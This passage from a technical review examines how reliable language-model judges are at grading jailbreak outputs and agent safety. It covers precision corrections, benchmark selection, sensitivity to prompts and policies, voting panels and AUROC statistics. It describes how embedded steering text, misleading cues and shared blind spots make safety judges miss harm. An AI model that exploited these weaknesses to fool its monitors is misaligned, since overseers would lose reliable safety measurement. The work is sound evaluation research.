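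Bin Safi's results support the same conclusion. Eight judges classified the same 900 responses from Qwen2.5-7B, and the share they marked as complying with the harmful request ranged from 1.0% to 24.8%. Human labels for a sample of 99 gave an estimate of 27.1%. For Gemma-3-12B, the judges' figures ranged from 0% to 19.9%, and the human estimate from 89 labels was 28.2%. The human estimates are imprecise and used a slightly different set of categories, so the highest judge figures may be close to the truth, but the lowest are clearly too low. One small judge found no compliant responses from Gemma-3-12B, yet agreed with the reference judge on 78% of all items because most of them were refusals.

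### Correcting attack success rates for precision

The coin-flip audit is better suited to measuring the filter's precision, the share of flagged responses that are harmful, because people labelled the flagged responses. Across the whole collection, StrongREJECT's precision was just 22%, though attacks that produced many flagged responses may have strongly influenced this figure.

The paper uses precision to correct attack success rates against the target model:

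corrected rate = reported rate × precision

An attack that draws many responses gives the judge more chances to flag a harmless one by mistake, just as rewording a claim many times gives an attacker more chances to fool a fact-checker. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless response in 1,000, an attack that draws 10,000 responses per request will appear to work on almost every request, even if the target model never gives a harmful answer. Picking the response with the highest harmfulness score makes the problem worse because it tends to select the judge's most confident mistakes.

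In one comparison of BoN, GCG and unmodified requests, BoN had the highest success rate before the correction and the lowest after it. The following invented figures show how this can happen:

| Attack | Reported success rate | Precision | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many samples | 90% | 0.3 | 27% |
| Few samples, altered request | 60% | 0.7 | 42% |
| Few samples, unmodified request | 40% | 0.8 | 32% |

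The correction assumes that each successful request depends on a single flagged response. But an attack that draws many samples may produce several, and it succeeds if any one is harmful. If the first attack in the table produces five flagged responses per successful request, and each independently has a 30% chance of being harmful, the chance that at least one is harmful is 83%. The corrected rate is then 0.9 × 0.83, or 75%, which ranks the attack first again. Flagged responses to the same request probably resemble one another, so the real rate would be between 27% and 75%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* therefore recommends collecting several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first.

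A judge's precision falls when harmful responses are rare, so researchers who apply a precision figure measured on an easily broken model to a robust one will correct too little for false positives.

Multiplying the reported rate by the judge's precision also doesn't account for harmful responses that the judge missed. Gao recommends this correction for the HarmBench judge, where it lowers reported rates by about 16%, but warns that it doesn't fix judges with a low true-positive rate. In Gao's test, Qwen2.5-7B had a precision of 0.94 but caught only 17.4% of the harmful responses, so the true number of harmful responses was about 5.4 times the number it flagged (0.94 ÷ 0.174). The correction would lower a count that was already far too low.

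### What counts as harmful

The labels in the coin-flip audit are based on intent to comply, so a response could count as harmful if the target model tried to help, even if its malicious code wouldn't run or its instructions would fail. Some judges use a different standard. StrongREJECT's written criteria, for example, give higher scores to specific and convincing answers. A judge that marks a useless attempt to comply as harmless may therefore disagree with the label even though it applied its own standard correctly.

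This difference in standards can explain some of the missed harm but few of the false alarms. The human standard is broader because it counts failed attempts as harmful, yet the labellers still called 78% of the flagged responses harmless. They would probably have called even more harmless if they had required useful instructions. Labelling mistakes can't explain much of the result either, since 95% agreement is far above the judges' accuracy.

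### Evidence on frontier judges

The researchers chose the audit's four judges from the safety literature. All four date from 2024 and are small by current standards, and the target models were also no longer the newest when the paper appeared. No published study appears to have run frontier judges from 2026 on the same labelled responses.

In Bin Safi's study, Claude Opus 5's judgments gave compliance rates of 22.0% for Qwen2.5-7B and 19.9% for Gemma-3-12B, which are closer to the human estimates than the small judges' rates. This doesn't show that Claude Opus 5 flagged the right responses, because equal numbers of misses and false alarms cancel out in the overall rate.

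In a harder test, Lee, Moon and colleagues used Jev's scores as rewards to train target models to respond safely, then had two people label 200 responses from late in training. The labellers found 10 harmful responses that Jev had confidently passed. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each caught only one.

That result covers only harmful responses that another judge had missed, so it doesn't show that frontier judges miss 90% of all harmful responses. The coin-flip audit also selected responses by another judge's verdicts, but it used the ones that judge had flagged. A frontier judge that caught 95% of all harmful responses could still miss most of these 10 if they were unusually subtle or their labels were debatable. The sample is also so small that a judge with a true detection rate of 40% would catch one or none in about 5% of such tests. The finding does suggest that old and new judges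 miss some of the same harmful responses, so replacing the judge may not remove those errors.

### Two benchmarks selected by judge accuracy

The coin-flip researchers also released two datasets. One of them, ReliableBench, is meant to reduce judging errors when testing attacks and target models. To build it, they ranked the 100 requests by how accurately the four judges had assessed the responses to each one, and kept the top 41. Average judge accuracy rose to 70%. The starting accuracy is 57% in the paper's text but 53% in a figure caption.

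Part of that gain is probably luck. The 2,746 responses cover 100 requests, or about 27 per request. Even if all the requests were equally difficult, the judges would be more accurate on some of them by chance, and keeping the top 41 would raise the average. The increase would be about 5 percentage points if the four judges made independent errors and about 9 if they always made the same ones. The reported gain of 13 to 17 points is larger, so some requests probably are easier to judge. But accuracy on new responses to the selected requests may well be below 70%. The researchers checked that the selected requests were easier across different attacks and target models, but they used the same labels for both the selection and the check.

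ReliableBench's selection of requests also changes what a safety score covers. Judge accuracy varied between categories of harm, and the researchers suggest that subtle propaganda may be harder to recognise than explicit violence. If the benchmark drops many requests for subtle propaganda, a target model could score well and still be easy to exploit for that purpose.

JudgeStressTest does the reverse and collects 971 difficult responses for testing judges. At most one of the four judges was right on each response. The paper describes these as cases that cause disagreement among judges, but on most of them three or four judges must have agreed on the wrong verdict. These responses make up 35% of the balanced set. Four judges with independent errors and an accuracy of 55% would produce about 24%, so the higher share is another sign that the judges share weaknesses.

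The researchers chose the items in JudgeStressTest so that the average accuracy of the original four judges can't exceed 25%. A new judge could therefore double their score by guessing. One that reversed the majority verdict of the old judges would do better still, although it would fail on ordinary responses. Incorrect human labels are also likely to be more common in this set than in the full collection, since a judge that gives the right verdict on a mislabelled response is marked wrong. For these reasons, a judge's score on JudgeStressTest is informative only alongside its score on responses that weren't selected for difficulty.

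## The choice of judge, prompt and panel

Different judges can give different results on the same claims. A single model may also change its verdict with a reworded prompt or on a second run. Combining several judges can remove some of this variation, but it helps much less when they make the same mistakes.

### Changing only the judge

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested eight judges on the same items. Four were open-weight Qwen3 models of different sizes, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four were successive releases of MiniMax's M2 model. Two models from other companies, GLM-5.1 and mimo-v2-pro, served as references. On three datasets, the judges chose the better of two responses. LLMBar contains 419 deliberately difficult pairs, while PandaLM (894 pairs) and Chatbot Arena (1,997) cover a broad range of requests. On a fourth dataset,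 Judge's Verdict, they graded 200 single answers on a three-level scale. The table shows accuracy.

| Dataset | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-32B | Best judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar | 0.463 | 0.678 | GLM-5.1, 0.900 |
| PandaLM | 0.779 | 0.769 | MiniMax-M2.7, 0.857 |
| Chatbot Arena | 0.625 | 0.688 | mimo-v2-pro, 0.742 |
| Judge's Verdict | 0.595 | 0.530 | GLM-5.1, 0.680 |

On LLMBar, the largest Qwen3 model was far more accurate than the smallest, but on PandaLM and Judge's Verdict it was no better. Yang and colleagues made 18 comparisons between neighbouring sizes or releases. After correction for multiple tests, the only significant differences were between the Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on LLMBar and Chatbot Arena. No step between MiniMax releases changed accuracy on the paired datasets by more than 0.022.

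Reversing the order of the two responses on LLMBar changed 32% of Qwen3-1.7B's verdicts and 12% to 15% of the MiniMax models' verdicts, with the newest MiniMax release at 15%. Across the eight judges, the more accurate ones tended to reverse fewer verdicts (a correlation of −0.957 between accuracy and reversal rate). This is partly because each pair has one right answer, so a verdict that changes with the order is wrong in one of the two orders. A judge that reverses 32% of its verdicts can therefore be right at most 84% of the time, averaged over both orders.

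Many of the verdicts that Qwen3-1.7B kept when the order was swapped were also wrong. If it was equally accurate in both orders, the verdicts it reversed account for 16 points of its 46% accuracy, so it chose correctly in both orders on about 30% of the pairs and wrongly in both on about 38%.

Newer judges seem to depend less on the order of the responses. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* compared seven language-model judges with eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer without writing any text. Beyond the changes that repetition alone caused, swapping the responses changed 21% and 37% of verdicts for two older OpenAI judges, at most 6% for the five judges from 2026, and up to 24% for the typed decision models.

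Two of those typed models, Perplexity Decider and Clef, are adapted from Qwen3.8-27B, which was also one of the seven language-model judges. When the prompt contained a false claim that most people preferred the worse response, the typed models changed 26% and 27% of their verdicts beyond chance, compared with 6% for Qwen3.8-27B. The results don't establish whether the extra training, the format of the request or the lack of a written explanation caused the difference, but they do show that naming the underlying model isn't enough to identify a judge.

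The ranking of judges under attack also depends on how researchers measure the damage. Li and colleagues ran seven attacks on ten judges that scored single answers. The attacks raised GPT-5's scores on 83% of the poor answers, by an average of about 1.2 points on a ten-point scale, adjusted for changes in quality. They raised the scores of JudgeLM-13B, a model trained for judging, on only 62% of the answers, but by a larger average of 1.7 points. An operator who accepts only answers above a high threshold may prefer GPT-5, since a small increase seldom lifts a poor answer above the threshold.

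### The wording of the prompt

Li and colleagues also tested four small judges with three widely used prompt templates. The judges had to choose between a good translation and a poor one that contained text meant to steer their decision. The table shows the share of comparisons in which the judge failed to choose the good translation, averaged over three attacks.

| Judge | Vanilla | Arena-Hard | Google Vertex |
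|---|---|---|---|
| OpenChat-3.5 | 11% | 2% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12% | 15% | 10% |
| Mistral-7B | 40% | 62% | 44% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14% | 1% | 43% |

No template was safest for every judge. Arena-Hard, which has the judge write its own answer before assessing the others, gave the best results with OpenChat-3.5 and Llama-3.1-8B and the worst with the other two. For Llama-3.1-8B, the choice of template changed the average failure rate by about 42 points. Under one attack, the rate ranged from 0% to 73%. (The paper gives an average of 13% for Llama-3.1-8B with the Vanilla template, but its figures for the three attacks average 14%.)

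These rates include mistakes the judges would have made without an attack, but those mistakes probably explain little of the highest rates. With the Google Vertex template, Llama-3.1-8B chose wrongly in 73% of comparisons under one attack and in none under another. If it often preferred the poor translations even without an attack, it should have made errors under both.

Li and colleagues then built their own template. They tried alternatives for one part of the prompt at a time, such as the judge's role or the criteria, and kept whichever best resisted a single attack on OpenChat-3.5. The new template worked well on some other judges, lowering the average failure rate to 17.5% for Mistral-7B and 3.6% for Qwen2.5-7B. But on OpenChat-3.5 itself, its failure rate was 6.1%, compared with 2.1% for the Arena-Hard template, even though the paper states that the new template consistently outperformed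 existing ones.

Simple additions to the prompt didn't help. In a separate test on translations, Li and colleagues put markers around the response, repeated the task after it, or added a warning to the instructions. Attack success rose by 1 to 4 points on average, which could be due to chance.

Prompt wording can also change verdicts when nobody is attacking. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two OpenAI judges compare ten pairs of responses, 20 times with each of two prompts that meant the same thing. The response that won most of the runs differed between the prompts in 5 of the 20 combinations of judge and pair. Many of the pairs were close, so some of these majorities could have changed by chance.

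### The wording of the policy

Rewording a written policy without changing its meaning shouldn't change a safety judge's verdict, but changing the meaning can change which verdict is right. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) tested both kinds of change on judges that labelled records of AI agents' actions as safe or unsafe.

In the tests of wording, a language model rewrote the policy by changing its sentence structure, replacing words with synonyms, or moving the exceptions to a section at the front. Three annotators had to agree that each rewrite kept the same meaning in six respects, including scope and exceptions. Weng and colleagues also ran the original prompt three times at temperature zero. They subtracted the flip rate across those repeats from the flip rate under rewriting to get the excess flip rate.

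In the tests of meaning, a lenient policy replaced a strict one. The last column of the table gives the share of verdicts that changed as a result, with nothing subtracted.

| Judge | Flips on repetition | Excess, all rewordings | Excess, moved exceptions | Flips, strict to lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 6.4% | 32.0% |
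| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 9.1% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 6.6% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | −0.8% | 59.0% |

GPT-5.4-mini's verdicts changed fairly often after a rewording, but almost as often when the prompt stayed the same. Across all rewordings, only Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash had a statistically significant increase in changed verdicts over the unchanged prompt. GPT-5.6 Sol, the only frontier model in the test, had no increase.

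In tests by Weng and colleagues, meaningless rewording changed less than 10% of verdicts beyond chance, while the lenient policy changed 32% to 71%, nearly all of them from "unsafe" to "safe", as it should. These results don't support their conclusion that judges react to meaningless rewording and to real changes of policy with "comparable strength". The effect of rewording can still matter when two agents have similar safety scores.

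A judge that changes many verdicts under the lenient policy may be changing too many. In half of the items that Weng and colleagues drew from this dataset, the human label depended on whether the standard was strict or lenient. If the 200 items in this test had the same proportion, a judge that matched the human labels would have changed about half of its verdicts. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed fewer, and DeepSeek-V3.2 changed more.

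The treatment of unusable answers affected the result more than the rewording did. After rewording, Gemini 3 Flash returned 153 answers in a broken format. Leaving them out gives the 7.6% excess in the table, but counting them as flips gives 26.6%. The ranking of judges also depended on the policy. Among the four smaller models, GPT-5.4-mini had the lowest excess with this policy and the highest with a second one.

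### Running the same judge again

In Yagubyan's main experiment, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini each compared 29 pairs of good responses 50 times at the default temperature. On average, 13.6% of the runs disagreed with the judge's most common verdict on that pair. The disagreement was concentrated in a minority of pairs. The median rate per pair was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, but for each judge the rate exceeded 20% on eight of the 29 pairs.

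The chance that a rerun changes the verdict is higher than the share of runs that disagree with the majority, because either run may be the unusual one. If 20% of runs disagree with the majority, two random runs disagree with each other 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of the time.

Yagubyan also shuffled the order of the responses between runs, so not all of the variation was random. A judge that favours the first response would change its verdict when the order changed. Setting the temperature to zero lowered the average disagreement to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

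A single run matched the majority verdict of all 50 runs 86.6% of the time. The majority verdict of three runs matched it about 90% of the time, and reaching 95% took 11 runs. For the 15 least stable pairs, reaching 90% took 15 runs. These figures measure agreement with the judge's own majority verdict, which may be wrong.

The judges' scores also varied when they rated the same response repeatedly, with a standard deviation of about 0.6 points on a ten-point scale. The average gap between the two responses in a pair was only 0.19 points for one judge and 0.36 for the other. This noise lowers AUROC by randomly putting closely matched claims in the wrong order. Averaging nine independent scores for each claim would reduce the standard deviation to about 0.2.

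### Confident verdicts and close calls

An operator can use a judge's stated probabilities to predict, to some extent, which verdicts will flip. Typed decision models are useful for studying this because they state a probability for each answer, and six of the eight gave the same verdict more than 99.7% of the time when given the same prompt again. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, misleading cues flipped 30% of the verdicts to which these models had given a probability below 0.6, but only 3% of those above 0.9.

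These figures pool all but two of the tests in which the verdict should have stayed the same. A statistical model that also accounted for the type of cue, the judge and the item found that each extra 0.1 of confidence multiplied the odds of a flip by 0.47. The odds are the chance of a flip divided by the chance of no flip. If 30% of verdicts flip at a confidence of 0.6, the odds are 0.3 ÷ 0.7 = 0.43, and the model gives:

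| Initial confidence | Odds of a flip | Chance of a flip |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.43 | 30% |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 17% |
| 0.8 | 0.09 | 9% |
| 0.9 | 0.04 | 4% |

The two tests left out of the pooled figures did not fit this pattern. Rewriting a response in an emotional tone, or adding an invented citation to the better response, flipped even confident verdicts. When the better response had the emotional tone, a typical model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%. An operator who sends only uncertain verdicts to a second judge would miss many of these errors. The rewrites may have made the responses less clear, in which case some of the changed verdicts were reasonable.

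Flip rates also leave out many score changes. In four of the tests, the typical model's probability moved by more than 0.10 on 19% to 24% of prompts while its verdict stayed the same.

### When a majority vote helps

Suppose a judge is right 70% of the time and its errors are independent from one vote to the next. The majority of three votes is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784

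If every vote contains the same errors, the accuracy stays at 0.7 however many votes there are. Yang and colleagues describe the cases in between with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones. In their model, each item has its own chance q that the judge gets it right. These chances follow a beta distribution with the parameters p(1/ρ − 1) and (1 − p)(1/ρ − 1), where p is the judge's overall accuracy. When ρ is high, most values of q are close to 0 or 1, so the judge gets the same items right or wrong every time. For a judge with an accuracy of 0.7, the model gives:

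| Correlation between errors | One vote | Three votes | Five votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.700 | 0.784 | 0.837 |
| 0.7 | 0.700 | 0.704 | 0.706 |
| 0.95 | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.700 |

Yang and colleagues measured correlations close to those in the lower rows. When a judge voted repeatedly on LLMBar, ρ was between 0.66 and 0.71 for the MiniMax models and between 0.94 and 0.97 for the Qwen3 models. The median difference between predicted and observed accuracy was 0.078 when the predictions assumed independent errors and 0.008 when they used the correlation.

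The paper's example of the weak effect of voting is Qwen3-1.7B, whose accuracy on LLMBar was 0.463 with one vote, 0.475 with three and 0.482 with five. The rise of 0.019 amounts to 8 of the 419 pairs and could be chance. This is a poor example of shared errors cancelling a gain, because the judge was wrong more often than right and independent votes would have lowered its accuracy, to 0.445 with three votes and 0.431 with five. Shared errors kept its accuracy close to where it started.

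Taking a majority vote over repeated runs of one judge improves accuracy only on items that the judge gets right in more than half of its runs, and reduces it on the others. Voting can therefore remove the judge's random errors, but it won't correct a factual error that it makes consistently or a bias that an attacker exploits.

Panels of different models don't fully solve the problem. The mixed panels that Yang and colleagues tested were also less accurate than they would have been if the judges' errors had been independent. How much the errors overlap may depend on what causes them. When Weng and colleagues reworded the policy, fewer than 20% of the items whose verdicts flipped for at least one of any two judges flipped for both, though random flips probably lowered this overlap. By contrast, *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* found that cues in or about the responses tended to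 flip the verdicts of typed decision models and 2026 language-model judges on the same prompts. The two groups' estimated sensitivities to each prompt correlated at 0.95. A mixed panel may therefore be better at cancelling quirks in how judges read instructions than at resisting a misleading claim.

Correlation also limits what averaging scores can do for AUROC. Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026), in *ROPOLL*, use a standard formula for the number of independent judges that a panel of N is worth, where γ is the correlation between the judges' errors:

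effective number of judges = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × γ)

Measured correlations between language-model judges were roughly 0.5, which makes three judges equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones and a panel of any size equivalent to at most two. Suppose each judge has an AUROC of 0.80, with bell-shaped errors of equal spread. Averaging three independent judges would raise AUROC to 0.93, but with a correlation of 0.5 it would rise only to 0.85. Even a very large panel with that correlation would reach only about 0.88.

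Judges can also discuss a case before deciding. Yang and colleagues let pairs of judges exchange up to three rounds of rebuttals on LLMBar. When Qwen3-4B was paired with GLM-5.1, accuracy rose by 0.243 between the first round and the final decision, to 0.897. But GLM-5.1 scored 0.900 alone, so the pair may have improved only by adopting the stronger judge's verdicts. The software also counted any unreadable first answer as a vote for response A, and the researchers did not record how often this happened.

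### Agreement without correctness

*A Coin Flip for Safety* proposes a score for how strongly a panel agrees about a response. If p is the share of judges that call the response harmful, the score is:

agreement = 1 − H(p), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

H is the entropy, a measure of how evenly the verdicts divide. With four judges, the score is 1 for a unanimous verdict, 0.19 for a three-to-one split and 0 for an even split. The score requires no gold labels, but it does not indicate which side is right, since a unanimous "harmful" and a unanimous "harmless" both score 1.

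The researchers compared this score with the judges' accuracy on each of the 100 harmful requests in their audit and found no reliable link. On several requests, the judges were almost unanimous and mostly wrong. The averages of the judges' scores also showed no clear relation to the human ratings. The link between this score and accuracy may be stronger in ordinary use, because the audit included only flagged responses, which probably made shared errors more common.

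A panel can be unanimous and wrong because its judges share errors. If four judges are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, all four will be wrong on one item in 10,000. If 5% of items mislead all four, the panel will be unanimously wrong at least 500 times as often.

In *Jagged Judges*, by contrast, agreement helped predict which verdicts would flip. The larger the majority among the nine judges before any challenge, the less likely they were to change their verdicts under pressure. This was the most effective signal the researchers found that doesn't require repeated runs.

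Both findings can hold because one concerns whether verdicts are correct and the other whether they change under pressure. Suppose a panel is unanimously right on 60 of 100 claims, unanimously wrong on 20 and divided on the other 20. Under pressure, judges change 10% of their verdicts on the unanimous claims and 50% on the divided ones. Agreement then predicts well which verdicts will change, even though a quarter of the unanimous verdicts are wrong. Those wrong verdicts would be hard to correct because the judges seldom change them. An operator who sends only divided cases to human reviewers would never find these errors, so the reviewers should also check a sample of unanimous verdicts.

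Weighting a panel's votes by confidence could make shared errors worse. Carro and colleagues assigned judges a false belief, and those judges tended to be less confident when they chose correctly. In a panel of such judges, weighting by confidence would give the wrong votes more influence.

### Averages that resist a bad judge

Panels that give scores usually report the mean, which a single failed judge can distort. If three judges score a good answer 7, 8 and 0, the mean is 5. Software may record such a zero when it can't read a judge's output. Acharya and colleagues found unreadable outputs in 0.6% of cases on one dataset and 3.4% on another, where the rate for the smallest judge was 33%.

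RoPoLL replaces the mean with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the judges' scores. When each judge gives a single score, this is the ordinary median, which is 7 in the example. For yes-or-no verdicts from an odd number of judges, it is the majority vote. RoPoLL therefore offers something new only when judges rate several qualities at once, such as helpfulness and accuracy.

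Acharya and colleagues tested the geometric median as a way to combine scores from panels of three judges, and corrupted some of the scores. In one test, they replaced 30% of the judges' ratings with random combinations of the highest and lowest possible scores. For a panel with 38 billion parameters in total, the typical error was 1.18 points with the geometric median and about 1.45 with the mean. A single judge with 675 billion parameters had an error of 1.55 under the same corruption. Without corruption, the geometric median's error was at most 6.4% higher than the mean's.

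The advantage was far larger, up to 540-fold, when the false scores could be extremely high or low. But many of those scores lay outside the rating scale, so a simple range check would have caught them. The ordinary median also did about as well in that test.

The method's guarantee assumes that fewer than half of the judges are corrupted, which means at most one in a panel of three. A low average rate of corruption doesn't ensure this for every item. If each judge independently has a 30% chance of being corrupted on an item, at least two of the three will be corrupted on about 22% of items (3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³).

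An attack on the claim itself makes the assumption harder to meet, because every judge reads the same misleading text. Suppose a false claim deserves a score of 2, but its wording persuades two of the three judges, and the scores are 8, 8 and 3. The median is 8 and the mean is 6.3, so the median, the robust method, has the larger error. Acharya and colleagues corrupted each judge's scores separately, so their tests don't cover an attack that exploits a weakness the judges share.

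Smaller errors in the scores don't guarantee a higher AUROC. If one of three judges scores every claim 0, the mean is too low for every claim, but it still ranks the claims by the sum of the other two judges' scores. The median would rank them by the lower of those two scores and discard the higher one.

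## Sample size, uncertainty and correction for judge error

Testing a judge on a new sample of claims would give a somewhat different result. With 100 claims, chance can move an AUROC by 0.1, which is as much as many attacks seem to move it. Judges also make errors that bias the rates estimated from their verdicts, and testing more claims doesn't remove that bias. Researchers can correct it with human labels, but only if the labels reflect how the judge behaves in the conditions they want to measure.

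### The standard error of AUROC

A standard error estimates how much a result would typically vary between repeated tests. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives an approximate 95% interval. For an AUROC of A, measured on n₁ true claims and n₀ false ones, Hanley and McNeil give this formula:

SE = √{[A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] ÷ (n₁ × n₀)}

Q₁ is the chance that two random true claims both outscore one random false claim. Q₂ is the chance that one random true claim outscores two random false ones. Researchers can count both from the scores or approximate them from the AUROC alone:

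Q₁ = A ÷ (2 − A)

Q₂ = 2A² ÷ (1 + A)

For an AUROC of 0.64, Q₁ is 0.471 and Q₂ is 0.500. With 50 true and 50 false claims, the standard error is √[(0.230 + 49 × 0.061 + 49 × 0.090) ÷ 2,500], or 0.055, so the interval is 0.64 ± 0.11. With 500 of each, it narrows to ± 0.03. Ten times as many claims make the interval about a third as wide, because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size.

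| AUROC | 95% interval, 50 true and 50 false | 95% interval, 500 true and 500 false |
|---|---|---|
| 0.48 | 0.37 to 0.59 | 0.44 to 0.52 |
| 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.75 | 0.61 to 0.67 |
| 0.95 | 0.91 to 0.99 | 0.94 to 0.96 |

With 100 claims, an AUROC of 0.64 is distinguishable from guessing (0.50), but 0.48 is not. A study would need about 3,300 true and 3,300 false claims to have an 80% chance of distinguishing an actual AUROC of 0.48 from 0.50. If two separate sets of 100 claims give 0.64 and 0.48, the difference is 0.16 ± 0.157, an interval that only just excludes zero.

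The size of the smaller class limits how precisely a test can estimate AUROC. At an AUROC of 0.64, the standard error is 0.070 with 20 true and 180 false claims, but 0.055 with 50 of each, even though the second test has half as many claims.

The approximations for Q₁ and Q₂ assume a particular shape for the distribution of scores, but Hanley and McNeil found that other shapes gave similar standard errors. *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 1* used 40 datasets from drug research to compare the formula with a method that uses the actual scores. The two agreed closely, and differed most on datasets with only 8 and 16 positive items.

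The formula is simpler for a judge that returns only verdicts. Its AUROC equals its balanced accuracy, so the standard error is half of √[TPR(1 − TPR) ÷ n₁ + FPR(1 − FPR) ÷ n₀]. With a true-positive rate of 0.64, a false-positive rate of 0.36 and 50 claims of each kind, the standard error is 0.048.

### Comparing two AUROCs on the same claims

Researchers who want to measure the effect of an attack usually test the judge on the same claims before and after it. Some claims are easy in both conditions and others are hard in both, so the two AUROCs tend to rise and fall together from one sample to the next. Their difference therefore varies less than it would with separate samples:

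SE of the difference = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2 × r × SE₁ × SE₂)

Here r is the correlation between the two estimates. Suppose an attack lowers AUROC from 0.70 to 0.60 on 50 true and 50 false claims. If the two figures came from separate samples, r would be 0 and the drop would be 0.10 ± 0.15, which could easily be chance. If they came from the same claims and r were 0.8, the drop would be 0.10 ± 0.07.

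DeLong, DeLong and Clarke-Pearson (1988), in *Comparing the areas under two or more correlated receiver operating characteristic curves*, showed how to estimate this standard error directly from the scores. For each true claim, their method computes the share of false claims it outscores, and for each false claim, the share of true claims that outscore it, counting ties as half. The eight-claim example from the section on AUROC illustrates the calculation. In that example, the attack adds 30 points to each false claim's score, which lowers AUROC from 0.906 to 0.531.

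| Claim and original score | Share before | Share after | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, 65 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| True, 55 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| True, 45 | 0.875 | 0.625 | 0.25 |
| True, 25 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| False, 45 | 0.625 | 0 | 0.625 |
| False, 15 | 1 | 0.625 | 0.375 |
| False, 10 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| False, 5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The average drop is 0.375 in both groups, which is the fall in AUROC. The variance of the drops is 0.0625 among the true claims and 0.03125 among the false ones. Dividing each variance by the number of claims in its group, adding the results and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.153. Treating the two AUROCs as if they came from different claims would give 0.277. (Four claims of each kind are too few for a trustworthy interval, but the steps are the same with 400.)

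Detecting a smaller difference between two tests requires many more cases. Emir, Can and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Sample size and power analysis for ROC AUC differences in diagnostic tests* how many cases are needed for an 80% chance of detecting a difference when the weaker test has an AUROC of 0.80. A difference of 0.10 required 36 to 142 cases in each class, while a difference of 0.02 required 909 to 3,709. Raising the correlation between the tests from 0.3 to 0.8 reduced the requirement by 49% for ratings on a coarse scale and 68% for continuous scores. Continuous scores required 24% to 53% fewer cases than coarse ratings, though the different formulas used for the two kinds of data may explain part of that gap.

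A researcher can use a paired comparison of AUROC for two judges that read the same responses, but not for one judge under two attacks on a target model, because the attacks produce different responses.

The bootstrap is an alternative that needs no special formula. A program draws claims at random from the test set, with replacement, until it has a new set of the original size. It calculates both AUROCs and their difference on the new set, then repeats the process many times. The middle 95% of the differences form the interval. Each claim must keep its scores from both conditions together, or the advantage of pairing disappears. *pROC*, a software package for ROC analysis, uses 2,000 repetitions by default and keeps the numbers of positive and negative items fixed.

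### Many versions of one claim

These formulas assume that the claims are independent, but researchers often test several rewrites of one claim or several responses to one request. If a judge has not learned that Kilimanjaro is in Tanzania, it will probably misjudge most rewrites of a claim about the mountain's location. Ten rewrites therefore provide less information than ten unrelated claims.

Statisticians call each group of related items a cluster. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives the standard correction:

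effective sample size = n ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

In this formula, n is the number of items, m is the average number per cluster, and ρ is the correlation between items in the same cluster. Suppose a test contains ten versions each of 50 true and 50 false claims, or 1,000 items in total. With a correlation of 0.5, the effective sample size is 1,000 ÷ 5.5, or about 182. An AUROC of 0.64 then has an interval of about ±0.08, instead of the ±0.03 it would have if the items were independent. The correction was designed for averages, so it is only a rough guide for AUROC.

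Clustering greatly increases the standard error on real tests. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculated standard errors for Anthropic models on MGSM, which contains 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages. Treating the ten versions of each problem as a cluster made the standard error 1.88 times as large. This implies a correlation of about 0.28 within clusters and reduces the 2,500 questions to an effective sample of about 700. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, clustering made the standard error 3.05 times as large.

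The audit in *A Coin Flip for Safety* had about 27 responses per request, so even a correlation of 0.1 between them would reduce its effective sample size from 2,746 to about 750.

Mixing up items and clusters can also produce a meaningless rate. Anthropic reported that Claude 2 gave a response worse than a fixed refusal on 4 of 328 harmful prompts. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* calculates a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that get such a response. Anthropic drew five responses per prompt, 1,640 in all. Dividing 4 by 1,640 would not give the share of harmful responses, because 4 is the number of prompts.

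Researchers can handle clusters by resampling whole claims in the bootstrap, keeping every version of each drawn claim and all their scores. *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026) applies the same method to a probe that detects attacks on computer-using agents, resampling from 20 recorded sessions rather than from the individual steps within them. *MisleadQA* (2026), a test of models with misleading context, resamples 489 groups of questions that share a source, and uses the same draws for every model and condition so that comparisons stay paired.

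The right cluster depends on what the result is meant to cover. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) grouped 12,032 exam questions into 14 subjects and compared nine pairs of models adjacent in a ranking. After the correction for clustering, five or six of the nine comparisons were inconclusive in almost every resample. That result applies when generalising to new subjects. Someone interested only in those 14 subjects could treat them as fixed and would have less uncertainty.

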